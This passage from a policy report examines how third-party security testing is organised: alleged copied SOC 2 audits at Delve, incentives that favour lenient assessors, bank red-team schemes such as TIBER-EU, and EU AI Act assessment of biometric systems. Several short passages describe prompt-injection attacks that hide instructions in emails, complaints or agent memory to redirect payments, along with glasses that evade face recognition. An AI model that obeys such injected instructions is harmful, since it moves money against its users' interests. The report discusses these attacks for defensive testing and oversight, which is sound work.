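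A single library could also lead every assessor to miss the same attack, creating the false confidence that AIUC warned the FSB about. Rival assessors could instead keep separate libraries and exchange them after a quarter's use. Vendors would then face several independent sets of tests, though a new attack could take another 13 weeks to reach the other assessors.

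## Delve: alleged fake audit reports and who checks the auditor

SOC 2 audits, which AIUC now offers in combination with AIUC-1, also have conflicts of interest. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of supplying hundreds of clients with near-identical reports whose conclusions came before the evidence. Delve denies this, and as of early December no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusation.

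### What SOC 2 is and who may sign it

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A company that handles other companies' data, such as a payroll processor, hires an accountant to examine how it protects that data, then gives the report to its customers. The examination can cover some or all of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report covers how well the company designed its safeguards as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether those safeguards worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

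The company describes its system and lists its controls, such as a clerk's approval for every payment above £2,000. The auditor must design the tests, write up the results and give the overall opinion. As in other audits, the tests normally check records and don't include attacks on the system.

Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a SOC 2 report. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explains that SOC 2 is an attestation, meaning an accountant's signed opinion on another party's claims, and not a certification. It carries the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. State laws reserve this work for CPAs. The Delaware Code, for example, counts any examination under the AICPA's attestation standards as an attest service.

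Dozens of software vendors sell tools that collect the evidence for these audits. Most aren't CPA firms and can't sign the audit reports, so some refer clients to accounting firms in their networks. Delve has such a network, though it says clients can also use their own auditor.

### What the anonymous author alleges

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to build Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, the university's student newspaper. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that the company promised certification in days, with AI agents doing the tedious work.

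In late December 2025, an unnamed sender emailed several hundred Delve clients, warning that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports and alleging that Delve was writing what the auditors should have written. One client's employee investigated with people from other clients. In March, the results were published under a pseudonym in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), along with copies of the files.

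The files include 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contain the same awkward sentence about security software. This is the most quoted figure in the case, but it is weak evidence about the auditing. The sentence comes from the system description, which is the client's part of the report, and many clients could have adopted the same template.

The 259 Type II drafts are stronger evidence. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and results in all of them, although these should be the auditor's own work. According to every draft, the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. Even if each client had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7% (0.99²⁵⁹). The sentence about security incidents is also missing the same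 verb in all 259 drafts.

The most serious allegation, from DeepDelver, is that some draft reports already contained the auditor's opinion and test results before clients had signed the drafts or described their companies. If those drafts became final reports without further testing, the auditor's conclusions would be worthless.

However, every leaked report is a draft, and drafts often contain placeholder text. Investigators could settle the question by comparing the signed reports with the auditors' working papers. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented board minutes and that overseas audit firms with American addresses approved reports without checking them. The working papers would help investigators assess the allegation about the audit firms too.

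DeepDelver's employer was an unhappy Delve customer, and DeepDelver admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and used Delve's reports in sales. This is a reason to be cautious about DeepDelver's claims regarding motives. The text counts are easier to trust because anyone with the files can repeat the searches.

### Delve's denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company is a software platform and doesn't issue audit reports. By its account, Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the client to edit, then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Delve attributes the shared wording to common standards and says its templates come from auditors. It describes the board minutes as starting points that customers should revise.

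This reply answers the point about the 493 drafts fairly well, but it doesn't explain why drafts would contain the results of tests that, on Delve's own account, hadn't happened yet. It also fits badly with Delve's earlier statement to clients, quoted by DeepDelver, that no two audit reports were the same.

In early April, Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and that it "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation involved in audit work, and offered active customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Kaushik did not admit to fraud, and blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data.

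In December, Kaushik had told clients that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true, since someone could have copied a file that Delve had left open. But even proof that the drafts were stolen wouldn't show whether auditors did the tests.

### What anyone has established since

Delve has acknowledged that the spreadsheet was exposed and that it linked to draft audit reports. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed the company, removed Delve from its directory. The Tech reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Neither the acknowledgement nor the removal establishes whether the audits were fake.

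The audit firms' role is also unclear. DeepDelver names Accorp as one of two firms that handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, by Delve customer Scape, says that Accorp was performing Scape's current audit and had passed through the AICPA's peer review programme. The blog Development Corporate reports that Accorp denies any affiliation with Delve. Both statements may be accurate, since a firm could audit Delve's customers without a formal tie to Delve.

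Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action over a data breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach after an attack through software called LiteLLM. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that the suit accuses Mercor, LiteLLM and "Delve AI Inc." of negligently failing to protect personal information. Delve had previously certified that LiteLLM's maker met certain industry standards. The complaint contains only allegations, and a court could decide the case without ruling on whether Delve's reports were fake.

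The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found in a settled order that the accounting firm BF Borgers had deliberately failed to follow auditing standards and had fraudulently issued audit reports. No comparable order against Delve or its auditors appears to exist.

In May 2026 the AICPA alerted the accountants who review other firms' work to the risk of copied SOC 2 reports, without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a SOC 2 audit is "nonconforming" under the guidance if the firm didn't tailor it to the client, so that its risk assessments, sample sizes and tests match those in its audits of other clients. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

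### Who checks the auditor

Peer review is the main routine check on a SOC 2 auditor. Another accounting firm examines a sample of the auditor's work, normally every three years. State boards can discipline a CPA, but they depend largely on complaints. The federal board that inspects the auditors of listed companies doesn't inspect SOC 2 work.

A reviewer who reads only one report can't see that it matches others, so the AICPA now advises reviewers who find warning signs to compare several reports, often about five. If a firm copied all its reports, comparing two would be enough to reveal it. If it copied 30% of them, a random five would include fewer than two copies about 53% of the time, and the firm could pass.

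Pearlman also notes, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed 20 reports a month could issue 360 before then. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, subject to approval by the programme's administrators, so peer review partly repeats the conflict of interest it is supposed to control.

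The software vendors create another conflict of interest. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about vendors that supply most of their clients, set their deadlines or sell the audit as part of a package at a fixed price. An auditor in that position has to please both the client and the vendor, and the vendor matters more because it controls future work. The AICPA's ethics code requires the auditor to set the audit fee and to turn down an arrangement that threatens its independence too much.

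### How lenient assessors can drive out careful ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why good used cars can disappear from a market where buyers can't tell them from bad ones. The same reasoning applies to audits and security tests.

Suppose a careful test of the invoice agent costs the assessor £20,000 and a lenient one costs £4,000. If customers could tell the reports apart, a careful report would bring the vendor £30,000 in extra business and a lenient one £5,000. Because they can't, every report is worth the average to the vendor. If half the assessors are careful, that average is £17,500, less than a careful test costs. Careful assessors leave, and the value of a report falls to £5,000. The vendor, its customers and the careful assessors all lose, because each careful report would have been worth £10,000 more than it cost.

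If more than 60% of assessors were careful, the average would cover their costs. But lenient firms would then make about £16,000 more per job, which would attract more of them until the share of careful assessors fell below 60%.

Audits have a further problem that used cars don't. Someone buying a car wants a good one. A vendor buying a security test may want a pass, so it might choose the lenient firm even if it could tell the two apart. The argument that lenient assessors win therefore rests on four premises:

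- Careful work costs more than lenient work.
- People who rely on a report can't tell which kind they have.
- The client picks and pays the assessor, and gains more from a pass than from learning about its weaknesses.
- A lenient assessor rarely suffers when a system it passed fails.

Careful AI testing costs more than running a stock set of attacks, which takes an afternoon. Skilled testers may need days to plant a note in an agent's memory and redirect a payment.

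An informed buyer can check a full report for the effort spent, the number of tries and the exclusions. The price can also be a clue. DeepDelver says Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, that would be $30 an hour for specialist work. DeepDelver also says that some large customers never opened the SOC 2 report, while others asked hard questions and the company lost deals as a result. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, warns that some organisations accept reports without checking their scope or method. For AI tests, even a full report can't show whether 300 hostile emails were any good. The premise that buyers can't judge the quality of the work therefore holds for badges and partly holds for reports.

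Whether the client wants a pass depends on who bears the loss. If a fraudster tricks the invoice agent, the vendor's customers lose the money, so the vendor may care more about the certificate than the flaw. A retailer that tests its own refund agent pays for every bad refund, so it has good reason to hire a strict firm. The premise that clients want a pass is strongest for reports that vendors buy to show others, the main use of third-party assurance.

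The last premise mostly holds too. Victims may never trace a theft to a prompt injection, and neither CREST's complaints process nor AIUC's insurance reliably pressures a lenient assessor.

Some testimony suggests that this mechanism operates in the SOC 2 market. In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted auditors who complained of fee pressure from fast, cheap competitors. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. These auditors have an interest in higher fees, and they gave no figures on how many careful firms have left. Pawlicki says most service organisations hire credible firms, so the lemons argument may describe the cheap end of the market better than the whole. No one seems to have measured the effect for AI security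 tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as software vendors choose and pay security testers.

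The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. They randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- The trial assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
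- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

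This is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks them. That finding should carry over to AI testing, because a security tester who needs the vendor to renew their contract faces much the same temptation.

The back-checks carry over less well. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but a second tester can confirm that the first tester sent 300 emails and counted the payments correctly only if the vendor has kept an exact copy of the agent. Repeating the same emails also doesn't test for attacks that the first tester never tried. Back-checks would therefore be more reliable at catching invented results than at catching unimaginative testing.

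The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. Most AI security tests are voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes a strict scheme can leave it or skip testing. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. The trial ran for only two years, which may be too short for auditors and factories to find ways around the new rules.

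### What each remedy would cost in AI testing

Random assignment, pooled fees and spot retests come directly from the Gujarat trial. Public reports and liability address other premises of the lemons argument.

| Remedy | How it might work for the invoice agent | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An independent body picks the assessor from a list of qualified firms | The vendor may get a firm that knows little about payment agents, and good firms lose the reward of repeat business |
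| Pooled fees | Vendors pay into a fund that pays assessors a set rate | Somebody has to run the fund, and a flat rate rewards firms for doing the minimum |
| Spot retests | A second firm repeats part of a randomly chosen test | Extra fees, and vendors must keep frozen copies of their agents |
| Public reports | The vendor publishes the full report after repairs | Attackers learn about unfixed weaknesses, and vendors may order narrower tests |
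| Liability | The assessor pays part of a customer's loss if it didn't do the tests it reported | Insurance, legal disputes over what caused the loss, and small firms leaving the market |

Spot retests look like the best place to start. If a retest costs a third of the original fee and the scheme retests one job in five, fees rise by about 7%. Even a few retests can expose a dishonest firm. If a firm fakes 20 of its 100 reports, there is about a 68% chance that five reports chosen at random for retesting would include at least one fake. An accreditation scheme such as CREST's could make retests a condition of membership without waiting for a law.

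Retests would also allow smaller penalties to deter lenient testing. In the earlier example, a lenient test saves the assessor £16,000. If customers prove negligence after only 2% of lenient tests, damages would have to exceed £800,000 per case to cancel out the saving, and few small firms could insure against that. If retests exposed 20% of lenient tests, a penalty of just over £80,000 would be enough.

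Public reports would let anyone run the kind of search that DeepDelver ran. Assessors would need to explain any matching text, because many AI tests properly use the same attacks and wording. Matching scores would be more suspicious. Two careful testers may both report no payments in 300 tries, but a dozen different agents are unlikely to make exactly 12 payments each.

Random assignment and pooled fees address the conflict of interest most directly, but they are the hardest remedies to introduce. Vendors don't have to join, and those with the most to hide would be the first to stay out. These remedies probably need a regulator or a group of large customers that refuses to accept any other kind of report.

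## Banks: a testing market built by regulators

A large bank in the EU can't leave a strict testing scheme the way a software vendor can. Its supervisor can order it to undergo a simulated attack, reject its choice of testers and read a summary of the findings. Regulators took more than ten years to build this market, which is the clearest precedent for security assurance in a sector where failure has serious consequences.

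### From a British scheme to an EU law

The Bank of England launched its testing scheme, CBEST, in 2014, after urging the Treasury and financial regulators to plan tests of the sector, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. CBEST tests are threat-led penetration tests of a bank's live systems, and they imitate criminals or foreign states likely to target the bank. Information about who these attackers are and how they work is called threat intelligence.

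The Dutch central bank, DNB, introduced a similar framework in 2016. The European Central Bank (ECB) used it in 2018 as the basis for TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). Countries could choose whether to adopt it. By September 2024, 16 had done so and financial firms had undergone more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024).

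The EU then made threat-led tests compulsory for the most important firms, which the authorities select. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers more than 20,000 financial firms, according to a lecture by Marko Buuri of Finland's central bank (Buuri (2026), in *DORA and TLPT testing*). All of them need basic security tests.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which financial firms must be tested. They include banks that matter to the global or national financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest stock exchanges and insurers. Authorities can exempt a listed firm if a test isn't justified, or add an unlisted one. A selected firm normally has to repeat the test at least every three years.

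### One test from start to finish

Suppose the ECB selects an invented Finnish bank with a branch in Sweden. The test would go roughly like this.

| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | A small control team inside the bank proposes which functions to test and hires the outside firms |
| Threat intelligence | Usually about 4 weeks | An outside firm studies the bank and its likely attackers, then proposes scenarios |
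| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack the bank's live systems |
| Reports and replay | Up to 10 weeks | Testers and defenders write reports and go through the attack together |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | The bank sends both to the authority |

These stages add up to about 60 weeks, which fits Buuri's estimate of 12 to 18 months for a whole test.

The bank's defenders, called the blue team, don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. Everyone involved uses a code name for the bank. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB may refuse to recognise the test if the defenders find out in advance.

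Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up". The control team might give them a password or connect their laptop to the internal network, so that the bank can also test its later defences. Real attackers may have many more months to find their own way in. The testers' report must list every leg-up, which lets the reader see how far the testers got without help.

Bank testers work on live systems and could crash a payment system that millions of people use, whereas the invoice agent's testers worked on a separate copy. The control team therefore assesses the risks beforehand and can suspend the test. In 2024 the ECB reported that no noteworthy incidents had occurred since TIBER-EU began.

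### How the scenarios stay current

The ECB published TIBER-EU in May 2018 and updated it in early 2025. The framework requires each test to start with new research into the bank and its attackers. It contains no list of attacks, and one written in 2018 would have been badly out of date by 2025.

The control team chooses at least three scenarios from those the intelligence firm proposes. Together, these scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information. The authority's test manager comments on the choice and approves the intelligence report.

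In July and November 2025, the security company Group-IB reported attacks on cash machines by a group that had breached at least two banks in Indonesia. In one case, the attackers hid a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a mobile modem behind a cash machine. They used it to reach the bank's network and moved towards the servers that control the machines, apparently to withdraw cash fraudulently, but the bank stopped them first. By March 2026, Buuri was using the case to teach students in Helsinki how to build a scenario. Testers could copy the attack at the Finnish bank without any change to the EU rules.

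The weakness of this arrangement is the three-year interval between tests. If a new attack appears at a random time, a bank waits 18 months on average for the next test that could include it. With quarterly retests, as under AIUC-1, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) attributes the interval to the cost and resources a test requires. Tests are more frequent across the sector as a whole. Britain's 13 tests in 2025 amount to one every four weeks, so testers could probably have tried a new method on some bank within a month or two. Other banks benefit only if the authorities share the findings, and before 2023 they shared CBEST findings only with participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus* (2023).

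Threat intelligence is also better at describing past attacks than at predicting new ones. The EU rules partly address this by letting the bank base one scenario on a threat that nobody has seen yet.

### Who may test, and what the supervisor sees

Under the EU rules, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The firm must provide five references and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. One company can supply both the intelligence and the attack if it uses separate staff for each. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must hire outside testers. Some other firms can use their own staff but must hire outside testers for every third test.

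The bank chooses and pays its testers, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules, but the authority can block a firm that doesn't qualify. The authority's test managers also approve the scope and the test plan. They receive progress reports at least every week during the 12-week attack, so a firm that did little work would have to hide it from them throughout.

The tests also have no pass mark. When a test ends, the authority issues an attestation, a signed statement that the bank ran the test according to the rules. It gives the dates, the functions in scope and the length of the attack, but not what the testers found. A bank gets the same attestation whether the testers reached all their targets or none, so it can't get a better one by hiring a lenient firm. This removes much of the incentive to choose lenient assessors that exists in the SOC 2 market. A bank might still prefer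 a short list of weaknesses, because its supervisors see the summary report and assess the repair plan.

Rob Wassink, a test manager at DNB, says in the Dutch Association of Insurers' *We always work with code names* that his team kept results from supervisors under the old voluntary scheme so that firms would speak openly about their weaknesses. The tested firm shared the results itself. Under DORA, the authority receives the summary and the repair plan for every compulsory test. That gives supervisors more power to make banks fix weaknesses, but may make banks less open. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank while its test is running.

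### When one country accepts another's test

Without mutual recognition, the Finnish bank could face one test at home and another in Sweden, each lasting more than a year. Under the EU rules, if the two countries share an important function, the authority leading the test tells the Swedish authority, which then has 20 working days to ask to observe or to appoint its own test manager. Observers receive the scope document, the summary report, the repair plan and the attestation.

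This works because every country that adopts TIBER-EU has to follow the same core requirements. The ECB says these requirements make results comparable and guarantee recognition within the EU. The exception is a voluntary extra test, which doesn't count towards the bank's compulsory test or change its date.

Countries can probably agree more easily because the tests have no pass mark, so each country only has to accept how the bank ran the test. Two assessors using EN 304 223, by contrast, might disagree about whether 30 days of logs are enough.

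### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises that year's 13 tests. The testers exploited unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, accounts with too many permissions, and networks without enough internal barriers. Some firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to spot an attack early. Helpdesks sometimes failed to check who was calling, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders.

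These are basic failures at some of the most closely supervised companies in Britain. Paperwork alone can miss them, which is a good argument for testing. Wassink recalls institutions whose basic security seemed in order after an audit, but testers later stole their "crown jewels".

The summary is less useful for measuring progress because it gives the number of successful tactics (469, about 36 per test) but not the number that failed, so readers can't work out a success rate. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real breaches at tested and untested banks. CBEST clearly finds weaknesses, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it reduces successful attacks.

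### Cost and the shortage of testers

No authority seems to publish what a test costs. A team of three, the smallest permitted, working full-time for the 12-week minimum would spend 180 person-days on the attack alone, six times the effort in the invoice agent's test. At an assumed €1,200 per person-day, that would cost €216,000, excluding threat intelligence and the bank's own staff. *Building cyber resilience in practice* (2026), a February conference report from Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, describes the tests as requiring significant internal and external resources.

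Demand can grow faster than the number of qualified testers. The EU's financial authorities received 111 responses to their draft rules. According to the European Commission, many respondents thought the requirements for testers and intelligence firms were too strict, given how few were available. The final rules let a bank hire a less qualified firm in exceptional circumstances if the bank reduces the extra risk and records how.

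Regulators have also tried to organise the supply of testers. In 2023 Denmark's central bank sought a main and a reserve supplier for its tests over four years (Danmarks Nationalbank, *Tender for a framework agreement on the delivery of TIBER-DK related services*, 2023). A long contract gives a firm a reason to train more people, but it could leave a small country dependent on one firm's methods. The Bank of England strongly encourages banks to change providers between tests, and asks those that don't to explain why. Its testers come from CREST-accredited firms.

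### What regulators have said about AI

The EU's testing rules don't mention AI, but they cover any computer system that supports a bank's critical functions. If the Finnish bank used an AI agent to release customers' payments, testers could attack the agent under the current rules.

The testers might never target the bank's AI agent, because the threat intelligence determines the scenarios. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) acknowledges that some functions included in the scope may not be tested. Researchers have recorded few real prompt injection attacks, so an intelligence firm will probably point the testers towards stolen passwords and careless helpdesks instead. The bank could use its one speculative scenario for the agent, for example by having testers hide instructions in a complaint about a missing payment.

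Even that would leave a gap, because testers who are trying to stay hidden can't send 300 hostile messages to estimate a success rate without the defenders noticing. They may learn that one message worked, but not whether such messages work 1% or 30% of the time. The bank would need a separate AI test for that, repeated more often than every three years. AIUC's advice to reassess AI after changes such as a new model applies here too.

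British and Danish regulators have treated AI mainly as a growing dependency and a tool for attackers. The Bank of England mentions banks' greater reliance on AI and attackers' use of AI-driven automation, but none of the common weaknesses it lists concerns an AI model. In July 2026 Denmark's financial regulator cited AI-driven threats as one reason for a joint stress test of the sector (Danish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks* (2026)). In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms that want to try AI systems in real markets. It mainly promotes responsible use of AI rather than simulating attacks.

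The EU rules also let several banks that share a technology supplier take part in a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. This would suit AI because many banks probably rent their language models from the same few developers, so one pooled test could replace several partial ones. However, the ECB expects to use pooled tests for the banks it supervises only in exceptional cases, and only if the supplier is willing.

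### What AI companies would lack

Banks had supervisors long before they had threat-led tests, and those supervisors could already demand documents, order repairs and follow up the next year. Most companies that sell AI agents have no such supervisor, so nobody would check whether they carried out a repair plan. The EU's AI Act puts some products under a regulator, but only for certain uses.

The number of companies would also be a problem. Regulators can oversee each test closely because few firms need one. Wassink's team at DNB had only nine people. If a regulator wanted 1,000 AI vendors to undergo a 14-month test every three years, about 390 tests would be running at any time. With each pair of test managers overseeing four, the regulator would need nearly 200 managers. It would be more realistic to give most vendors lighter tests and perhaps the riskiest 50 full ones.

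Banks could also draw on a mature testing industry when CBEST began, yet testers are still scarce. A rule requiring five years' experience of attacking AI agents would exclude almost everyone in 2026, because ChatGPT didn't exist five years earlier. No firm appears to hold even CREST's new accreditation for testing AI.

The lack of a pass mark would also work less well for AI vendors than for banks. A bank's attestation is mainly for authorities that can also read the summary report. The invoice company's customers cannot read it, so from an attestation without results they would learn only that somebody had tested the agent properly. They would need at least the main findings and the status of the fixes.

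The easiest AI systems to start with would be those banks already use, because banks have supervisors, security staff and experience with testers attacking their systems. A supervisor could ask for a yearly test of any agent that can move customers' money, using new threat intelligence each time. It could begin with volunteers, as the Dutch central bank did with intelligence-based security tests nine years before DORA made them compulsory.

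## Biometric systems under the EU AI Act: mandatory assessment before the standards exist

The EU AI Act requires an outside assessment of some biometric AI systems, which recognise or classify people by their faces, voices or movements, before anyone can sell them. The standards for judging these systems are still drafts, and no assessor appears to have the authority to issue the certificate. Bank regulators, by contrast, ran voluntary tests for years before the EU made them compulsory. In July 2026 the EU moved the start date for the biometric requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

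### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its first point covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. The wording, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

If a company sells football stadiums a camera system that compares every face at the gate with photographs of 500 banned fans, the system performs remote identification, because the fans haven't claimed to be anyone. The list covers this use only if EU or national law permits it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives a less obvious example, a system that searches media archives for the faces or voices of selected public figures. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face is not on the list.

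A bank that checks a new customer's selfie against a passport photo is also only verifying an identity. Criminals have more reason to attack that check than the stadium's cameras, since fooling it could give them a bank account. The list therefore reflects the risk to people's rights more closely than the risk of attack, and mandatory assessment will not cover some of the biometric systems that most need a security test.

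The provider, the company that develops and sells the system, first decides for itself whether the rules apply. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The stadium system wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because its alarms determine whom the stewards stop.

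### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system resilient against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, with measures against poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidential data and flaws in the model. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

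An assessor of the stadium system might send volunteers through the gate 300 times as banned fans. Suppose the system recognises them 97% of the time with bare faces but 60% when they wear glasses printed with a pattern that disrupts recognition. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal the difference.

Two assessors could reach opposite decisions and both defend them under the word "appropriate". One could fail the system because a pair of glasses defeats it four times in ten, while the other could pass it because stewards also check tickets and few fans would bother trying to defeat it.

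The provider could make the system less strict about what counts as a match, so that it catches more people in glasses, but it would also stop more innocent people. With a false match rate of 0.1%, a crowd of 40,000 produces about 40 wrong alarms. If 20 banned fans turn up with bare faces, about 19 alarms are right, so two alarms in three are wrong. At a false match rate of 0.5%, there would be 200 wrong alarms per game. An agreed standard could set out how assessors should weigh missed banned fans against wrong alarms.

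### Who does the assessment

The rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* depend on whether the provider can use harmonised standards, which give a presumption of compliance. The Commission can also write substitutes, called common specifications. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission.

| Situation of the biometric provider | Who assesses the system |
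|---|---|
| It has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Neither kind of document exists | A notified body |
| It has applied only part of a harmonised standard | A notified body |
| The EU has restricted part of a standard | A notified body, for that part |

Until the standards exist, the provider can't assess itself, and the notified body has no agreed way to measure whether the glasses are a serious problem. The drafters probably meant outside assessment as a safeguard for cases where no standard exists, which makes sense for a new technology, but it means the Act relies most heavily on assessors when they have little to work from.

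Most other systems in Annex III, such as those that screen job applicants, never need a notified body, whether or not standards exist. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that postponed the duties, did not change these biometric rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced only the paragraph of Article 43 on AI covered by other product laws, such as those for medical devices. It also treats a product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The product's declaration of conformity must cover those requirements, so someone still has to decide whether the glasses matter.

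### What a notified body does

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. It can get full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

A notified body that finds the provider's tests convincing might therefore never attack the system. It can access the trained model only on a reasoned request, after trying every other reasonable method. This restriction protects trade secrets, but without white-box access the notified body has to guess patterns for the glasses instead of computing them.

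If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the quality system periodically and may retest the product, but it has no quarterly schedule like AIUC's, so a new type of glasses that appears in the second year might go untested until the fourth.

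The provider usually chooses the notified body and signs a contract with it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, report that legal scholars have criticised this reliance on private firms. As a safeguard, the provider must declare in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. This prevents it from applying to several and keeping the most lenient, although it can still contact several before applying.

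Under the Omnibus, if a company builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The provider still pays, but it no longer seems to choose the assessor. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

### The state of the standards

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, has drafted prEN 18282, the standard that would set out how assessors should apply Article 15's security rules. National standards bodies could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), and no result seems to be public.

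The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers poisoned data, poisoned models, evasion, attacks on confidential data and model flaws. It deals separately with how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. Its testing chapter has sections on what the attacker is assumed to know and on red teaming. The section on acceptance criteria matters most to an assessor who has to pass or fail the stadium system, but it takes up less than a page.

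The draft also lets a provider replace a measure that isn't reasonably attainable with another, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. That is sensible while defences are immature, but it means two assessors could still disagree after the standard is finished. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so a notified body has to rely on something else to cover ordinary ones, such as a weak administrator password.

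The other standards are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging, went out for comment in May 2026. The quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025, and publication is planned for 31 January 2027, about 15 months later. If the cybersecurity draft also took 15 months, CEN and CENELEC would publish it in August 2027, less than four months before the rules apply. The EU would then still have to cite it in the Official Journal.

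Several things slowed work on the standards. The Commission asked for them in 2023, before the Act was final, so the experts began writing to a text that was still changing. The work also involves national bodies from 34 countries, and nobody has settled how to measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

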